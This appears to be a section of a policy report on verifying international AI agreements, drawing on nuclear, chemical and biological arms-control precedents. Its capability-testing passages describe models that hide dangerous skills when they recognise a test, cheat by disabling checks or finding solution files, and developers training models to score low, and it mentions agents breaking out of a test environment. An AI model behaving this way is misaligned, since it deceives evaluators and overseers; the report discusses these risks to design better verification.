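Calculations in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014) indicated that the method could reliably detect missing material. A team led by Philippe later compared real objects in the laboratory, as Cosmos' *Fake nuclear warheads exposed with neutron imaging* reports. A lack of demand held the method back, because no treaty required anyone to inspect warheads. In APS's *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, Goldston called the situation "Wait and Hurry Up". Inspectors also need good reason to trust the reference object, because the test shows only that two objects match, and two identical fakes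 would pass.

High cost still limits the digital version, in which State A's developer would prove a claim about a computation instead of an object. The table's first row gives a measurement by Karvonen and colleagues, and the other rows extrapolate it to larger tasks. The table assumes that proof time grows in proportion to the amount of arithmetic and that a machine costs $2 an hour.

| What the developer proves | Time on one machine | Cost |
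|---|---|---|
| One token, 7 billion weights | 44 minutes | $1.50 |
| One token, 500 billion weights | 2.2 days | $105 |
| 299 such tokens, chosen at random | 1.8 years | $31,000 |
| One training step on 4 million tokens, 500 billion weights | 72,000 years | $1.3 billion |

These figures are rough, and a proof for a large model may need more memory than one machine has. They still suggest that a government could spot-check inference by spreading the work over a hundred machines for a week. Checking training this way is impractical with proofs this slow. One H100 could carry out the training step in the last row in about eight hours, and a full run has many thousands of steps. Until proofs take millions of times less computation, reviewers will have to check training by repeating parts of it on a machine that both sides trust.

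### Who builds the checking machine?

The host fears that the machine will leak secrets, and the inspector fears that it will show "yes" whatever it measures. Whichever side last handles the machine alone can rig it against the other. In the Trilateral Initiative, the host country would have manufactured the equipment and certified that it could not be used to spy. The IAEA then could not have used its normal methods to make sure that the readings were genuine, and Shea called making sure of this the agency's most challenging task.

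AI makes this task harder. The Trilateral engineers removed every unnecessary function from their computers so that specialists could examine what was left. But a machine that repeats frontier training needs modern AI chips, each with tens of billions of transistors. Baker and colleagues list confirming that a finished chip matches its published design as an unsolved problem. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* points out that old, well-known technology is easier for both sides to trust. However, running the check on older chips would take longer, and the results would differ slightly because the chips are different.

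Both sides could gain some confidence by building more machines than they need. Suppose State A supplies ten, and the inspectors choose one to install and take the other nine apart. If State A has rigged only one machine, there is a 10 per cent chance that the inspectors will install it. If State A has rigged them all, the inspectors have nine chances to notice. State A could dismantle some of the inspectors' devices in the same way. The method works only if the specialists can recognise tampering, so the parts that handle the final answer should be as simple as possible.

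Giving the machine to a neutral secretariat would not solve the problem. Coe and Vaynman accept that a third party could in principle see everything and report only whether a state had complied. But both sides would have to believe that it was impartial and that the rival's spies had not infiltrated it. American intelligence reportedly infiltrated the UN inspections in Iraq. Developing the machine jointly, as Goldston prefers, seems sounder because each side would know from the beginning what it was supposed to contain.

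### Why chemical companies agreed and drug companies did not

Governments negotiated an inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention from 1995 to 2001. The final draft would have required them to declare relevant laboratories and factories and to accept visits. In July 2001 the United States rejected it, arguing that it would put national security and confidential business information at risk without making cheating easier to detect. The American drug industry had opposed routine visits because it feared losing trade secrets.

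Commercial secrecy was only part of the reason. Daley also mentions disputes over export controls and over biodefence, which involved secret government work. He draws on Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) to explain why the technology made the politics worse. A fermenter can produce vaccines or weapons, so inspectors have to look closely. It is also part of a legitimate industry, so a close inspection reveals much about that industry's ordinary work. AI chips also have both civilian and military uses and are embedded in legitimate industry.

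The American chemical industry, by contrast, helped negotiate the Chemical Weapons Convention and urged the Senate to approve it. Chemical companies wanted to distance themselves from poison gas, and they had taken part in trial inspections and helped write the confidentiality rules. The convention also restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that have not joined, and the industry warned that it could lose up to $600 million a year in sales if the United States stayed out. By June 2014, inspectors had visited more than 2,000 industrial sites, according to the American Chemical Society.

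A frontier AI developer has more in common with a drug company than with a chemical maker. A chemical maker's advantage often lies in a large plant and years of experience, which a visitor cannot carry away. A drug company may depend on a strain of microbe that a thief could regrow from a swab, and model weights are just as easy to copy. Developers are therefore unlikely to accept the chemical industry's inspection rules unless the checking equipment makes copying the weights practically impossible.

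Trade could still give them a reason to join. Belfield proposes that only countries with certified regulation be allowed to import advanced chips, much like the restriction on chemicals. This rule would put pressure on most countries, but much less on the United States, whose companies design most of the chips, or on China if it learned to make enough of its own.

### Does better analysis make agreement harder?

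Daley argues that monitoring and the fear of espionage can reinforce each other. A state that worries about espionage restricts the data it provides, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. Better AI analysis can extract more evidence of cheating from the same data, but also more secrets, which makes the inspected state more cautious. Politicians who dislike the agreement then use the remaining doubt to demand stricter checks. These checks increase the fear of espionage, so better monitoring could make agreement harder.

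The 2021 article argues that a state will accept monitoring more readily if it can control what the other side collects and see proof that the control works. A fixed camera meets these conditions fairly well, but human inspectors do not, because nobody can stop them from looking around or find out what they remember. AI analysis does worst of the four technologies assessed. A state that keeps its algorithms secret cannot show a rival what they will find, so the rival cannot tell which seemingly harmless details it should hide.

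Raw data sent abroad could reveal secrets, which is a serious objection to sending it. If State A reported a daily power reading from each of its 40 sites, the secretariat would receive about 3,600 readings a quarter. An analyst could combine them with hiring notices and satellite images to work out when laboratories run their largest experiments and how often the equipment fails. Better software could extract more from the same files ten years later, so Daley wants strict limits on how long anyone keeps them.

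The loop is much weaker if the analysis happens inside an information barrier. Suppose a sealed machine at each site gives one yes-or-no answer a week, at a fixed time. The secretariat would receive 520 answers a quarter, nearly all of them "yes" if State A was honest, and no program could recover a training method from them. Engineers could install a better detector inside the machine and catch more cheating without releasing more information, although both sides would have to examine the machine again after each update.

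If one in a thousand of the sealed machine's answers was a false "no", State A would face about one false accusation every six months, and each could lead to a visit in which inspectors learn things the machine would have kept secret. The machine also cannot limit what intelligence services learn elsewhere. But they would collect that information without an agreement too, so most of it should not count as a drawback of joining.

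Daley himself asks for monitoring that separates the evidence of compliance from everything else, but he calls it conjecture whether this can work against a determined state. He seems right for now, because no two rival governments have yet built and accepted such a system for AI. Until they do, his warning applies fully to the power readings, operators' logs and site visits that reviewers would have to rely on.

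## Can capability tests by different countries be compared?

A foreign team with access to the model could repeat State A's tests without visiting a data centre or reading any code, so the evaluation row looks like the easiest part of the declaration to check. State A reported that its best released model was above the national warning level for cyber-attack and below it for biology. If the foreign team also gets the model to carry out a difficult attack, that confirms the cyber result. The biology result is much harder to confirm, because both teams may have got low scores by failing to bring out an ability the model has.

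Counting chips takes little more than reading serial numbers, but a capability score depends on how well the testers do their job. A model with a low score may have abilities that the testers failed to elicit.

### Why one model gets different scores

"Elicitation" means drawing out a model's abilities, for example by rewording the instructions or giving the model tools, more time or more attempts. The number of attempts alone can change a result greatly. A model that solves each task on one attempt in five scores 20 per cent if testers allow one attempt, but about 89 per cent if they allow ten and count any success. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the first guidance document from NAAIMES, the international network of national AI institutes, tells testers to report such settings with their results. It also warns them not to use the questions that produce the final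 score to tune their instructions, and suggests reserving 20 to 30 per cent of the questions for the last run.

Two teams may also test different versions of a model under the same name. Companies that serve a model to customers sometimes compress its weights or limit how much text it can read at once, and either change can lower its score. Even if fingerprints of the weights match, the teams may have run the model differently. The teams must also agree on whether to switch off the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous questions.

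Other faults push scores up. The model may have been trained on the questions or very similar ones. It may also cheat by searching for the answers online, disabling the checks on its work or finding a solution file that the testers left behind. NAAIMES recommends cutting off internet access where a task does not need it and scanning transcripts for shortcuts.

It is harder to correct for a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. Testers can count how often a model remarks in its written reasoning that a task looks artificial. But as NAAIMES points out, a model that makes no such remarks may still have recognised the test, and measuring unspoken recognition is still an open research problem. This casts more doubt on reassuring results than on alarming ones, because a model that holds back a dangerous skill during tests gets the same low score as a model that lacks it. A second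 team using the same kind of test would probably make the same mistake.

### Joint tests by national institutes

The network behind this guidance began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists the ten members in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026): Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Together they develop and try out shared testing methods.

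China is not a member. Its counterpart body, the China AI Safety and Development Association, mainly represented China in international discussions and did not appear set up to test frontier models when the Carnegie Endowment (2025) studied it. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tabassi, Renda and Wyckoff, 2026), China also wants to build alternative institutions for governing AI. A joint test between the United States and China would therefore need a separate arrangement.

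Members of the network have run three joint exercises. The second, in February 2025, examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The third and largest, described in UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, tested agents, models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks.

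In the part that Singapore led, teams tested two models on about 1,500 tasks involving fraud or the leaking of sensitive information. They ran the tasks in nine languages, including Farsi, Hindi, Kiswahili and Mandarin. The models behaved safely in about 40 per cent of the English tasks. In its best language, one model behaved safely in about 57 per cent of tasks and the other in about 35 per cent. The best results in an earlier exercise based on conversation were about 99 per cent.

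Two other models graded the agents' work, and people in the participating countries checked the grades. One grader disagreed with the people in about 23 per cent of cases and the other in about 28 per cent. In most languages the graders were too lenient. Errors of this size could hide a real difference between two countries' models. If a model completed 40 per cent of its tasks and the grader wrongly passed another 23 per cent, its score would be 63 per cent.

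British, Australian and EU teams tested two openly available models on hacking exercises. They all began with the same settings, including ten attempts at each task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and then each team varied some of them. One model became less accurate when testers raised the "temperature", a setting that makes answers more random, while the other hardly changed. Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes. That may not hold for stronger models, and NAAIMES cites other British research on cyber tasks in which higher token limits raised success rates. The models also ran into faults in the test computers on 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks they failed, and these faults may have caused some of the failures.

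The organisers set out to study methods, not to rank models. They concluded that testers should try out settings on a few tasks for each model, set the token limit beyond the point where more tokens help, and check that every task is solvable. The 2026 guidance adds that teams should always grade answers in the same way but may need to give different models different instructions to see the best each can do. It does not cover how to interpret results or discuss agents in detail, though the members plan to take up agents next.

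The United States is not on the published lists of participants in the second and third exercises, so the other institutes have had little practice reconciling their results with American ones.

### An examination for chemical laboratories

The OPCW needs rival governments to trust a laboratory's analysis of a suspicious sample, so it uses only laboratories that keep passing a test. Under OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026), a laboratory must hold a recognised quality accreditation, normally take the test every year, and have earned three A's, or two A's and a B, in its last three tests. A laboratory that falls short stops receiving real samples. In March 2026 there were 29 designated laboratories in 24 countries, and four of the laboratories were suspended.

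Laboratories have 15 days to look for suspicious compounds in six samples, according to Forensic Magazine's *National Lab to Complete Real-world Proficiency Tests for Chemical Weapons*. In the round that ended in March 2026, a South Korean defence laboratory prepared the samples and a Spanish one reviewed the answers. Participants had to find seven chemicals. OPCW (2026) reports that 12 of the 25 regular participants received an A, eight a B, three a C and two a D.

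The examiners grade the evidence as well as the answer. Seven of the eight laboratories that got a B had identified all seven chemicals but supplied too little data for one of them. A Hungarian laboratory also identified all seven but got a D because its data did not adequately support any of them. Laboratories from China, Iran, Russia, Britain and the United States all earned A's, so each of these governments would have difficulty dismissing the others' chemists as incompetent.

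Even this test is easier than analysing real samples. *Sample Proficiency Test exercise*, an account of a trial at America's Lawrence Livermore laboratory, explains that chemists taking the test at the time were told which container held the sample and which was a blank. A real sample arrives with a blank and a control, in three unmarked containers.

### Measuring each other's explosions

A frontier model's capability score is like an estimate of the size of another country's nuclear explosion in that the testers have no known true value to check it against. When chemists are tested, the examiners can check the results because they know what they put into the sample.

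The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground tests to 150 kilotons. American analysts estimated the size (yield) of Soviet tests from distant seismic stations, with a formula based on explosions in Nevada and the Sahara:

magnitude = A + B × log(yield) + correction

A and B are constants estimated from past tests, and the correction allows for differences in the rock. Hot rock under Nevada weakens seismic waves, so an explosion of the same size looks bigger almost anywhere else. The Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska in 1965, according to van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*. In 1977 an Air Force review panel recommended only about half the correction the data suggested for the Soviet sites. Soviet tests therefore looked larger than they were, and in the 1980s Washington repeatedly accused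 Moscow of "likely" violations.

Officials also misused the random error. They put the uncertainty of the seismic method at a factor of two, which means that 95 per cent of readings for a 150-kiloton explosion should fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might really have been 300. But a 300-kiloton explosion had less than one chance in 40 of producing a reading as low as 150, and about the same chance of producing one above 600, so a country that cheated could not count on the error being in its favour.

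In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to hold the Joint Verification Experiment at each other's test sites. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*, the explosions were to yield between 100 and 150 kilotons. The Soviet Union preferred seismic measurements. The United States wanted CORRTEX, a method in which engineers lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb and measure how fast the shock wave crushes it.

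CORRTEX measured the Nevada explosion on 17 August 1988 at 155 to 163 kilotons, apparently over the treaty limit, while Soviet seismic stations measured it at 140. Neither government treated this as a violation, since CORRTEX had a stated uncertainty of about 30 per cent. The second explosion was at Semipalatinsk in Soviet Kazakhstan on 14 September. In *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, Sykes and Ekstrom calculated its yield from seismic waves as 113 kilotons, very close to the on-site measurements.

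The two sides also exchanged data on earlier tests and wrote detailed rules for verification. In September 1990 the US Senate unanimously approved the treaty, 16 years after it was signed. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* credits the scientists with building the confidence that made ratification possible. Van der Vink and Paine are more sceptical, arguing that well-calibrated seismic methods could have matched CORRTEX. They also argue that opponents of a complete test ban favoured CORRTEX because it cannot detect secret explosions and so could not help police such a ban. Both accounts can be true. The experiment gave officials fewer technical reasons for delay, but that helped only because both governments wanted the treaty ratified by then.

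### A joint experiment for AI

Panda and McKeon propose an "expert verification exchange" and urge specialists to prepare technical work even if a political agreement seems unlikely. Capability testing would suit such an exchange. Experts could start with models anyone can download, so neither side would have to reveal a secret. The cost would also be modest. The Nevada explosion cost $25 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*. Giving a model ten attempts at each of 1,000 tasks, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt, would cost about $125,000 at an assumed $5 per million tokens, plus the cost of staff.

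Both teams would first test the same reference models, to learn how far their methods differ. Suppose State A's team and a rival's team each run the same 1,000 tasks, with these invented results:

| Model | State A's team | Rival's team | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small public model | 31% | 35% | 4 points |
| Large public model | 52% | 60% | 8 points |
| State A's frontier model | 58% | 74% | 16 points |

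At 95 per cent confidence, the margin of error from chance alone is about 3 points either way for each score, 4 for the gap between two teams, and 6 for the difference between two gaps. The 4-point gap could be chance, but the 8-point gap suggests that the rival's team is better at elicitation. The gap on the frontier model is 8 points wider still, which chance does not easily explain. State A's testers may have held back, or they may have used instructions that suited older models. Reviewers would need the transcripts to find out which.

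Without the reference models, the rival might have treated all 16 points as evidence of bad faith. But a correction worked out on public models may not fit a new one, just as the Nevada formula did not fit Alaska. In the network's hacking exercises, the same change in sampling temperature lowered one model's score but barely changed the other's. Teams should therefore use several reference models, including a recent one.

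The experiment could also copy the OPCW's use of unknown samples. Organisers would train a model to show a particular skill only under certain conditions, and see which teams discovered it. A team that missed the skill would have to explain why before entering the next round, as the OPCW requires of its laboratories. Failing would be a good reason to distrust the low scores a team reports, though passing would not prove that it could find every skill that might be hidden in a frontier model. Organisers should also include a few impossible tasks as blanks. If a model "solves" one, it has found a loophole, and the testers can then check whether it used the same trick on other tasks.

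Teams also need the same budget of tokens, attempts and staff time, or the team with more resources will tend to report more dangerous capabilities. A fixed budget makes scores comparable, but an attacker may use far more. Each team should therefore report its score after using, for example, a tenth, half and all of the budget. If the score is still rising at the end, the model can probably do more than the final score shows.

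When two sound tests disagree, reviewers should give more weight to the higher score, because it shows something the model did. Always taking the higher score would overstate the model's ability a little, since luck affects both scores. If each test had only 100 tasks and the model's true success rate were 50 per cent, the higher score would be about 3 percentage points too high on average.

A second team could come from a country with no frontier developers. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* makes this case for Australia, which has no leading laboratory to favour and no frontier programme that would benefit from a rival's secrets. The article concedes that Beijing is unlikely to see an American ally as neutral. Such a team may also have less experience with the best models, and an entry examination would reveal this. Australia's institute should gain some of that experience, since Anthropic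 has agreed to joint evaluations with it, together with the American, British and Japanese institutes.

### Keeping the questions secret

Sharing a hard test can do harm, because the questions that best show whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon may also point to the difficult steps and how to overcome them. UK AISI reports that Canada's institute wants testers to be open about their aims and methods but to practise "selective disclosure", withholding details such as test sets on weapons and hacking, and what they have learned about getting round safeguards.

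A developer that obtains the test questions can also train its model on them. In most tests, this raises the score without a matching gain in ability. In a test for dangerous skills, a developer that wanted a reassuring result could instead train its model to do badly on those questions. Testers may reveal the questions unintentionally, because a company that runs the model on its own servers can record whatever they ask.

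One solution is for each team to write its own questions, deposit a cryptographic fingerprint of them beforehand, and run them inside a sealed machine that releases only the scores and their margins of error. Teams would also have to retire questions after use. A stock of 1,000 would last a year at 250 per quarterly declaration, but the margin of error on each score would be about 6 points, twice what it would be if all 1,000 were used at once.

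The OPCW's examiners partly avoid the problem. None of the seven chemicals in their latest round was a chemical weapon. They used related substances such as thiodiglycol, which forms when mustard gas breaks down in water. AI testers can also set harmless tasks that need similar skills to dangerous ones, such as finding the fault in an ordinary but difficult laboratory procedure. A substitute task gives weaker evidence the less it resembles the dangerous one, so the two governments would have to agree on the substitutes before they saw any scores.

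## How could national reports be pooled for international review?

A reviewer can learn more from State A's form by comparing it with other countries' forms. Chips that one country exported should appear among another's imports, and a low test score is more believable if a second government also got one. But somebody has to collect the forms, decide which governments may read them and work out what the figures mean. Governments already pool reports on nuclear material, chemicals, underground explosions, germ research and greenhouse gases, using a quite different method for each.

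### Five working designs

| Design | What states send | Who analyses it | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA safeguards | Monthly changes in nuclear stocks, and a full inventory after each stocktaking | IAEA staff, using their own inspectors' measurements | IAEA staff; other governments mostly see conclusions |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Yearly declarations of plants, production and trade | The secretariat, which inspects some of the plants | Other members, depending on the confidentiality class |
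| Test-ban monitoring | Raw signals from sensor stations | A data centre in Vienna, then each member's own experts | All members |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Yearly reports on laboratories, vaccine plants, outbreaks and past programmes | Nobody, officially | All members; some reports are public |
| Paris climate agreement | Emissions and progress, every two years | Expert teams drawn from a list that governments nominate | The public |

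The IAEA verifies national reports on nuclear material. Each state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement must run its own accounting system for this material, and inspectors check the state's records against their own measurements.

Two regional bodies work between governments and the IAEA. In the European Union, plant operators send their accounts directly to the European Commission's nuclear inspectorate, Euratom, which passes them on to the IAEA, so national governments have no chance to alter the figures first. Argentina and Brazil, which had both run secret enrichment programmes, set up a joint agency called ABACC in 1991, whose inspectors from each country visit the other's plants. The IAEA checks both countries as well, because two neighbours could agree to overlook each other's secret work.

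The Chemical Weapons Convention's secretariat inspects plants and compares what exporters and importers report about the same trade. Many of these figures disagree, often for innocent reasons.

The test-ban organisation's data centre lists the events that its sensors detect, and each member judges whether an event was a nuclear test. The organisation does not ask governments to declare their explosions. A weakness of the system is that the stations belong to the countries that host them. In August 2019 a deadly explosion at a Russian naval test range released radiation, and within days several Russian monitoring stations stopped transmitting. A Russian official said that sharing the data was voluntary. At least two of the stations later supplied the missing data.

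Nobody officially checks the reports that members file under the Biological Weapons Convention. A unit of a few people circulates them but has no power to test them. The Soviet Union filed reports from the first round in 1987, while its Biopreparat organisation was developing germ weapons. Many members don't file a report. In 2010 about 70 of the 163 members did (roughly 43 per cent), and by the early 2020s about 100 of some 185 did (a little more than half).

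Reviews under the Paris agreement are supposed to be "facilitative, non-intrusive, non-punitive". Experts check whether a country has followed the agreed methods and suggest improvements, but they are not allowed to judge whether its climate target is good enough. This helps countries that want to report well but lack the staff. But a mild procedure does not guarantee that countries will stay in the agreement, and the United States left in January 2026.

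### Raw data or summaries?

Sharing raw data lets each government do its own analysis, so nobody has to trust the secretariat's judgement. This works for earthquakes and explosions because seismic signals reveal little about the host's industry, but power readings from a data centre reveal much more.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, yearly declarations for plants that make ordinary organic chemicals give production only as a range: under 1,000 tonnes, 1,000 to 10,000, or above 10,000. On a similar form for AI, State A might report only how many of its training runs used between 10^26 and 10^27 operations. Rivals would learn less about State A's methods, but the form would be the same whether a run used 3 × 10^26 operations or 9 × 10^26.

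An AI secretariat would do better to receive exact figures but publish only ranges. The detailed records could stay in sealed storage in their home country, with cryptographic fingerprints of them held abroad.

Reports also need common units, and choosing them is partly political. Climate reports convert every gas into tonnes of carbon dioxide. A tonne of methane counts as 28 tonnes over a century but 84 over 20 years, so Paris members had to agree on one period and chose the century. Converting chips into H100-equivalents requires a similar choice, because the result depends on the number format used to compare them. Governments should fix the conversion table in the agreement and revise it on a set date. Reviewers could then recalculate old totals from the counts of physical chips.

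### Who may read what?

The chemical secretariat classifies information as restricted, protected or highly protected. The government that supplies the information proposes its class. Members receive the declarations they need to judge one another's compliance, but the handling rules are stricter for higher classes.

The entries in State A's form would divide naturally into three classes, according to who may see them. Any member could see the national chip total, the number of large training runs and the number of serious incidents. A few named officials in each country might see the list of sites and the exact size of each run. No foreign government should receive details of how the weights are protected, since these would help a thief, and the secretariat may not need to keep a copy either. The agreement should fix the class of each entry beforehand, because a government will be tempted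 to put every awkward figure in the most restricted class.

### Independent sensors

Governments reported that production of CFC-11, a gas that damages the ozone layer, had ended by 2010. In 2018, scientists who sample the air at remote stations found that emissions had been rising for several years. A year later, researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after Chinese officials acted against illegal producers. Comparing national reports would not have revealed this production, because no government had reported it.

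Nothing carries evidence of AI activity to a neutral country as the atmosphere carries radioactive material. The nearest substitutes are satellite images and foreign suppliers' records, which can work without the host country's help, and meters at declared sites. A meter can stop sending data, as the Russian stations did, so an agreement should specify how long a gap may last before inspectors are entitled to visit.

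Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, looked for patterns in 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 treaties signed between 1959 and 2015. Inspectors who work for an institution use remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of inspectors whom one government sends to another. The dataset's ten clauses protecting satellites and other national technical means from interference, and its seven bans on concealment, are all in treaties between two countries. An AI treaty among more than two countries that protected such monitoring would be new, and they think it would be worth having.

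### Rivals only, or everyone?

Two rivals can inspect each other directly, and in the same dataset 95 per cent of the mechanisms in two-country treaties work this way. Treaties with many members use institutional inspectors in 47.4 per cent of cases, against 4.9 per cent for two-country treaties. Much of this difference arises because the number of pairs of countries grows quickly with membership, from one pair with two members to 45 with ten and almost 18,000 with 190. These percentages describe what negotiators wrote into treaties and do not measure which kind of inspector caught more cheating.

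A small agreement would be quicker to negotiate and would expose secrets to fewer people, but it would not cover the countries that package, resell or rent out chips. Members of an open agreement could trace chips across borders, but they would include many governments with no frontier developer, some of which might leak what they read.

The ABACC arrangement between Argentina and Brazil suggests a way to combine bilateral and multilateral inspection. The United States and China could inspect each other's largest sites, while a wider secretariat collected chip and trade records from all participants and kept the right to check the two big powers. The precedent is encouraging but not close, because Argentina and Brazil had already begun to reconcile before they admitted each other's inspectors, and neither had a lead that it expected to decide their rivalry.

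### One false figure in two designs

State A declares that its second training run took 3 × 10^26 operations. Suppose the true figure is 6 × 10^26, because the developer left out the reinforcement learning that followed the first stage. The run used three linked sites with a total of 225,000 H100-equivalents. At the usual assumed speed, the declared operations would take 39 days and the whole run would take 77.

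Under an IAEA-style design, the developer first reports its figure to the national authority. Suppose the developer declares only half the chip time it used. If it rented the chips from a cloud company, the authority could see from the rental records that it had them for twice as long as the declared run needed. If the developer owns its data centres, the authority has no second record to check and would forward the false figure abroad with its endorsement. Inspectors who then visited would not detect the false figure by confirming that every chip was in its place.

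They also sample the chips' work. The missing half used 3.2 per cent of State A's quarterly capacity, so nine or ten of 299 random samples should land on it. But a model attempting practice tasks is doing inference. If the sealed machine is built to report only "training" or "inference", it will correctly report "inference" each time, and the sampling will not expose the false figure. Checking something else, such as which customer had asked for the work, probably would.

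Now suppose State A's neighbours rely on a test-ban-style network, in which meters at the three sites send power readings to every member. Analysts would see the regular rhythm of training for 39 days. After that, the readings would look more like those of a site serving customers. A careful analyst might notice that demand never dropped at night, but governments without such analysts would probably notice nothing. A rival that did notice would be suspicious but have no right to see the operator's records, so State A could explain the steady demand by saying that its customers lived in many time zones.

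The first design may never raise the suspicion, and the second raises it without resolving it. Each would benefit from the other's evidence, since inspectors could use the meter readings to identify the 38 days to ask about. If the omission was an honest mistake, reviewers in a Paris-style process might well find it first, because they would ask how each country counts reinforcement learning.

### Four proposals

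Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new organisation that would involve industry, as the OPCW does, and monitor continuously, as the test-ban organisation does. A Global AI Monitoring Network would collect electricity data, chip export records, patterns in cloud service use and voluntary readings from operators. Inspectors would visit the largest sites routinely, and would also visit when something looked unusual or a member requested it. The proposal followed a two-day research event in April 2026 at which about 60 people worked with arms-control data.

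The most original part is an automatic trigger, by which an anomaly in computing activity would start a challenge inspection without any government having to make an accusation. This would address the problem that has kept challenge inspections for chemical weapons from being used, which is that governments are reluctant to accuse a country with a powerful friend. How much of a burden the trigger would be depends on the number of false alarms. The building-level power meters described earlier would produce about four a quarter across State A's 40 sites, or some 15 unnecessary inspections a year, which a large country might tolerate. The weak point is that the readings are voluntary, so a cheating operator could stop sending them.

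According to the proposal, an inspector at the IAEA or OPCW earns $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a frontier company may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Paying $500,000 to each of the 400 inspectors that State A might need would cost $200 million a year. But most of them would guard meters and read serial numbers, so only a few dozen might need to be highly paid specialists. The OPCW also loses experience because it limits staff to seven years of service, and AI inspectors' knowledge would go out of date much faster than a chemist's.

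Belfield proposes building an International AI Agency in five phases. National institutes would first test frontier models, then develop their international network. Governments would then agree on safeguards at AI summits, begin to monitor compliance, and finally try out audits and inspections of data centres. The agency would also promote research and share the benefits of AI, as the IAEA does with nuclear energy. National institutes have partly carried out the first two phases through their joint tests.

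Belfield's case rests on how few companies are involved. Each item that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, but many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. He accepts that his proposals would be much less compelling if better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, removed the need for huge data centres. The gradual approach also has a political drawback. The agency would grow out of cooperation among American allies, so China would be asked to join an institution whose rules its rivals had written.

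Scher and colleagues propose starting with two rivals, the United States and China, which would form an Executive Council that could later admit others. A technical body would coordinate restrictions and checks, and each country would also verify compliance independently. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. State A's average site would pass the upper limit in about nine hours, so all three of the state's declared runs would exceed it many times over and be banned.

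The draft also restricts research that could lead to superintelligence or weaken verification. Inspectors would enforce this restriction largely through interviews and whistleblowers, which seems much harder than counting chips. A small laboratory could also carry out a run that needed approval without anyone watching its machines, because sixteen H100s, the most that anyone could keep together outside a monitored site, would reach 10^22 operations in about 18 days. The draft's main advantage is that it deals first with the two governments whose refusal would prevent any agreement from working. The draft acknowledges that the political will for it does not exist.

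Martin and Kelly argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026) that frontier development and deployment can be constrained in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. An auditable rule would help international review even if governments first adopted it domestically, because foreign reviewers could ask for the audit as well as the company's own account.

### What the United Nations has set up

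In August 2025 the General Assembly created two bodies for AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence on AI's opportunities and risks each year. It is separate from the Scientific Advisory Board that wrote the brief on verification. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for governments and others, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

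Neither body can require a declaration or inspect anything, and their mandate excludes military AI. The panel could still help a later review, for instance by proposing a common way to count training compute. But the General Assembly appointed its members in February 2026 over American objections, so the United States may not accept even its technical advice.

### Washington and Beijing

The US and Chinese governments discussed AI at three summits in 2026. After President Trump's visit to Beijing in May, MLex's *US, China agree on AI safeguards for advanced models* (2026) reported that they had agreed to set up shared guardrails. The Next Web described Trump's remarks on the flight home as more a signal about procedure than a policy.

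Chinese and US officials then held AI talks in September, alongside trade negotiations. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) described the talks as the first AI dialogue between the two countries and noted that Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails at the time.

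President Xi's state visit to Washington later that week produced the clearest commitments so far. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The governments set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with another round due by the end of November, and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthrough but cites analysts who thought such working groups could stop disputes from escalating.

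The American text even calls the subject "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese text calls it AI, though that may be only a matter of taste. An incident channel needs a definition of an incident, and neither text gives one. If a State A developer's agents broke out of a test environment and harmed nobody abroad, officials would have to decide for themselves whether to use the channel.

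Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi asked for closer coordination on AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their overall relationship. The account reports no agreement on AI and does not mention the dialogue round due that month.

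Other reports of the meeting describe more agreement. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026) says the leaders agreed to set up minimum guardrails, which the Chinese account does not confirm. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who told CNBC that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision by AI. That principle would be valuable, but nothing in State A's form would help anyone check whether it is followed.

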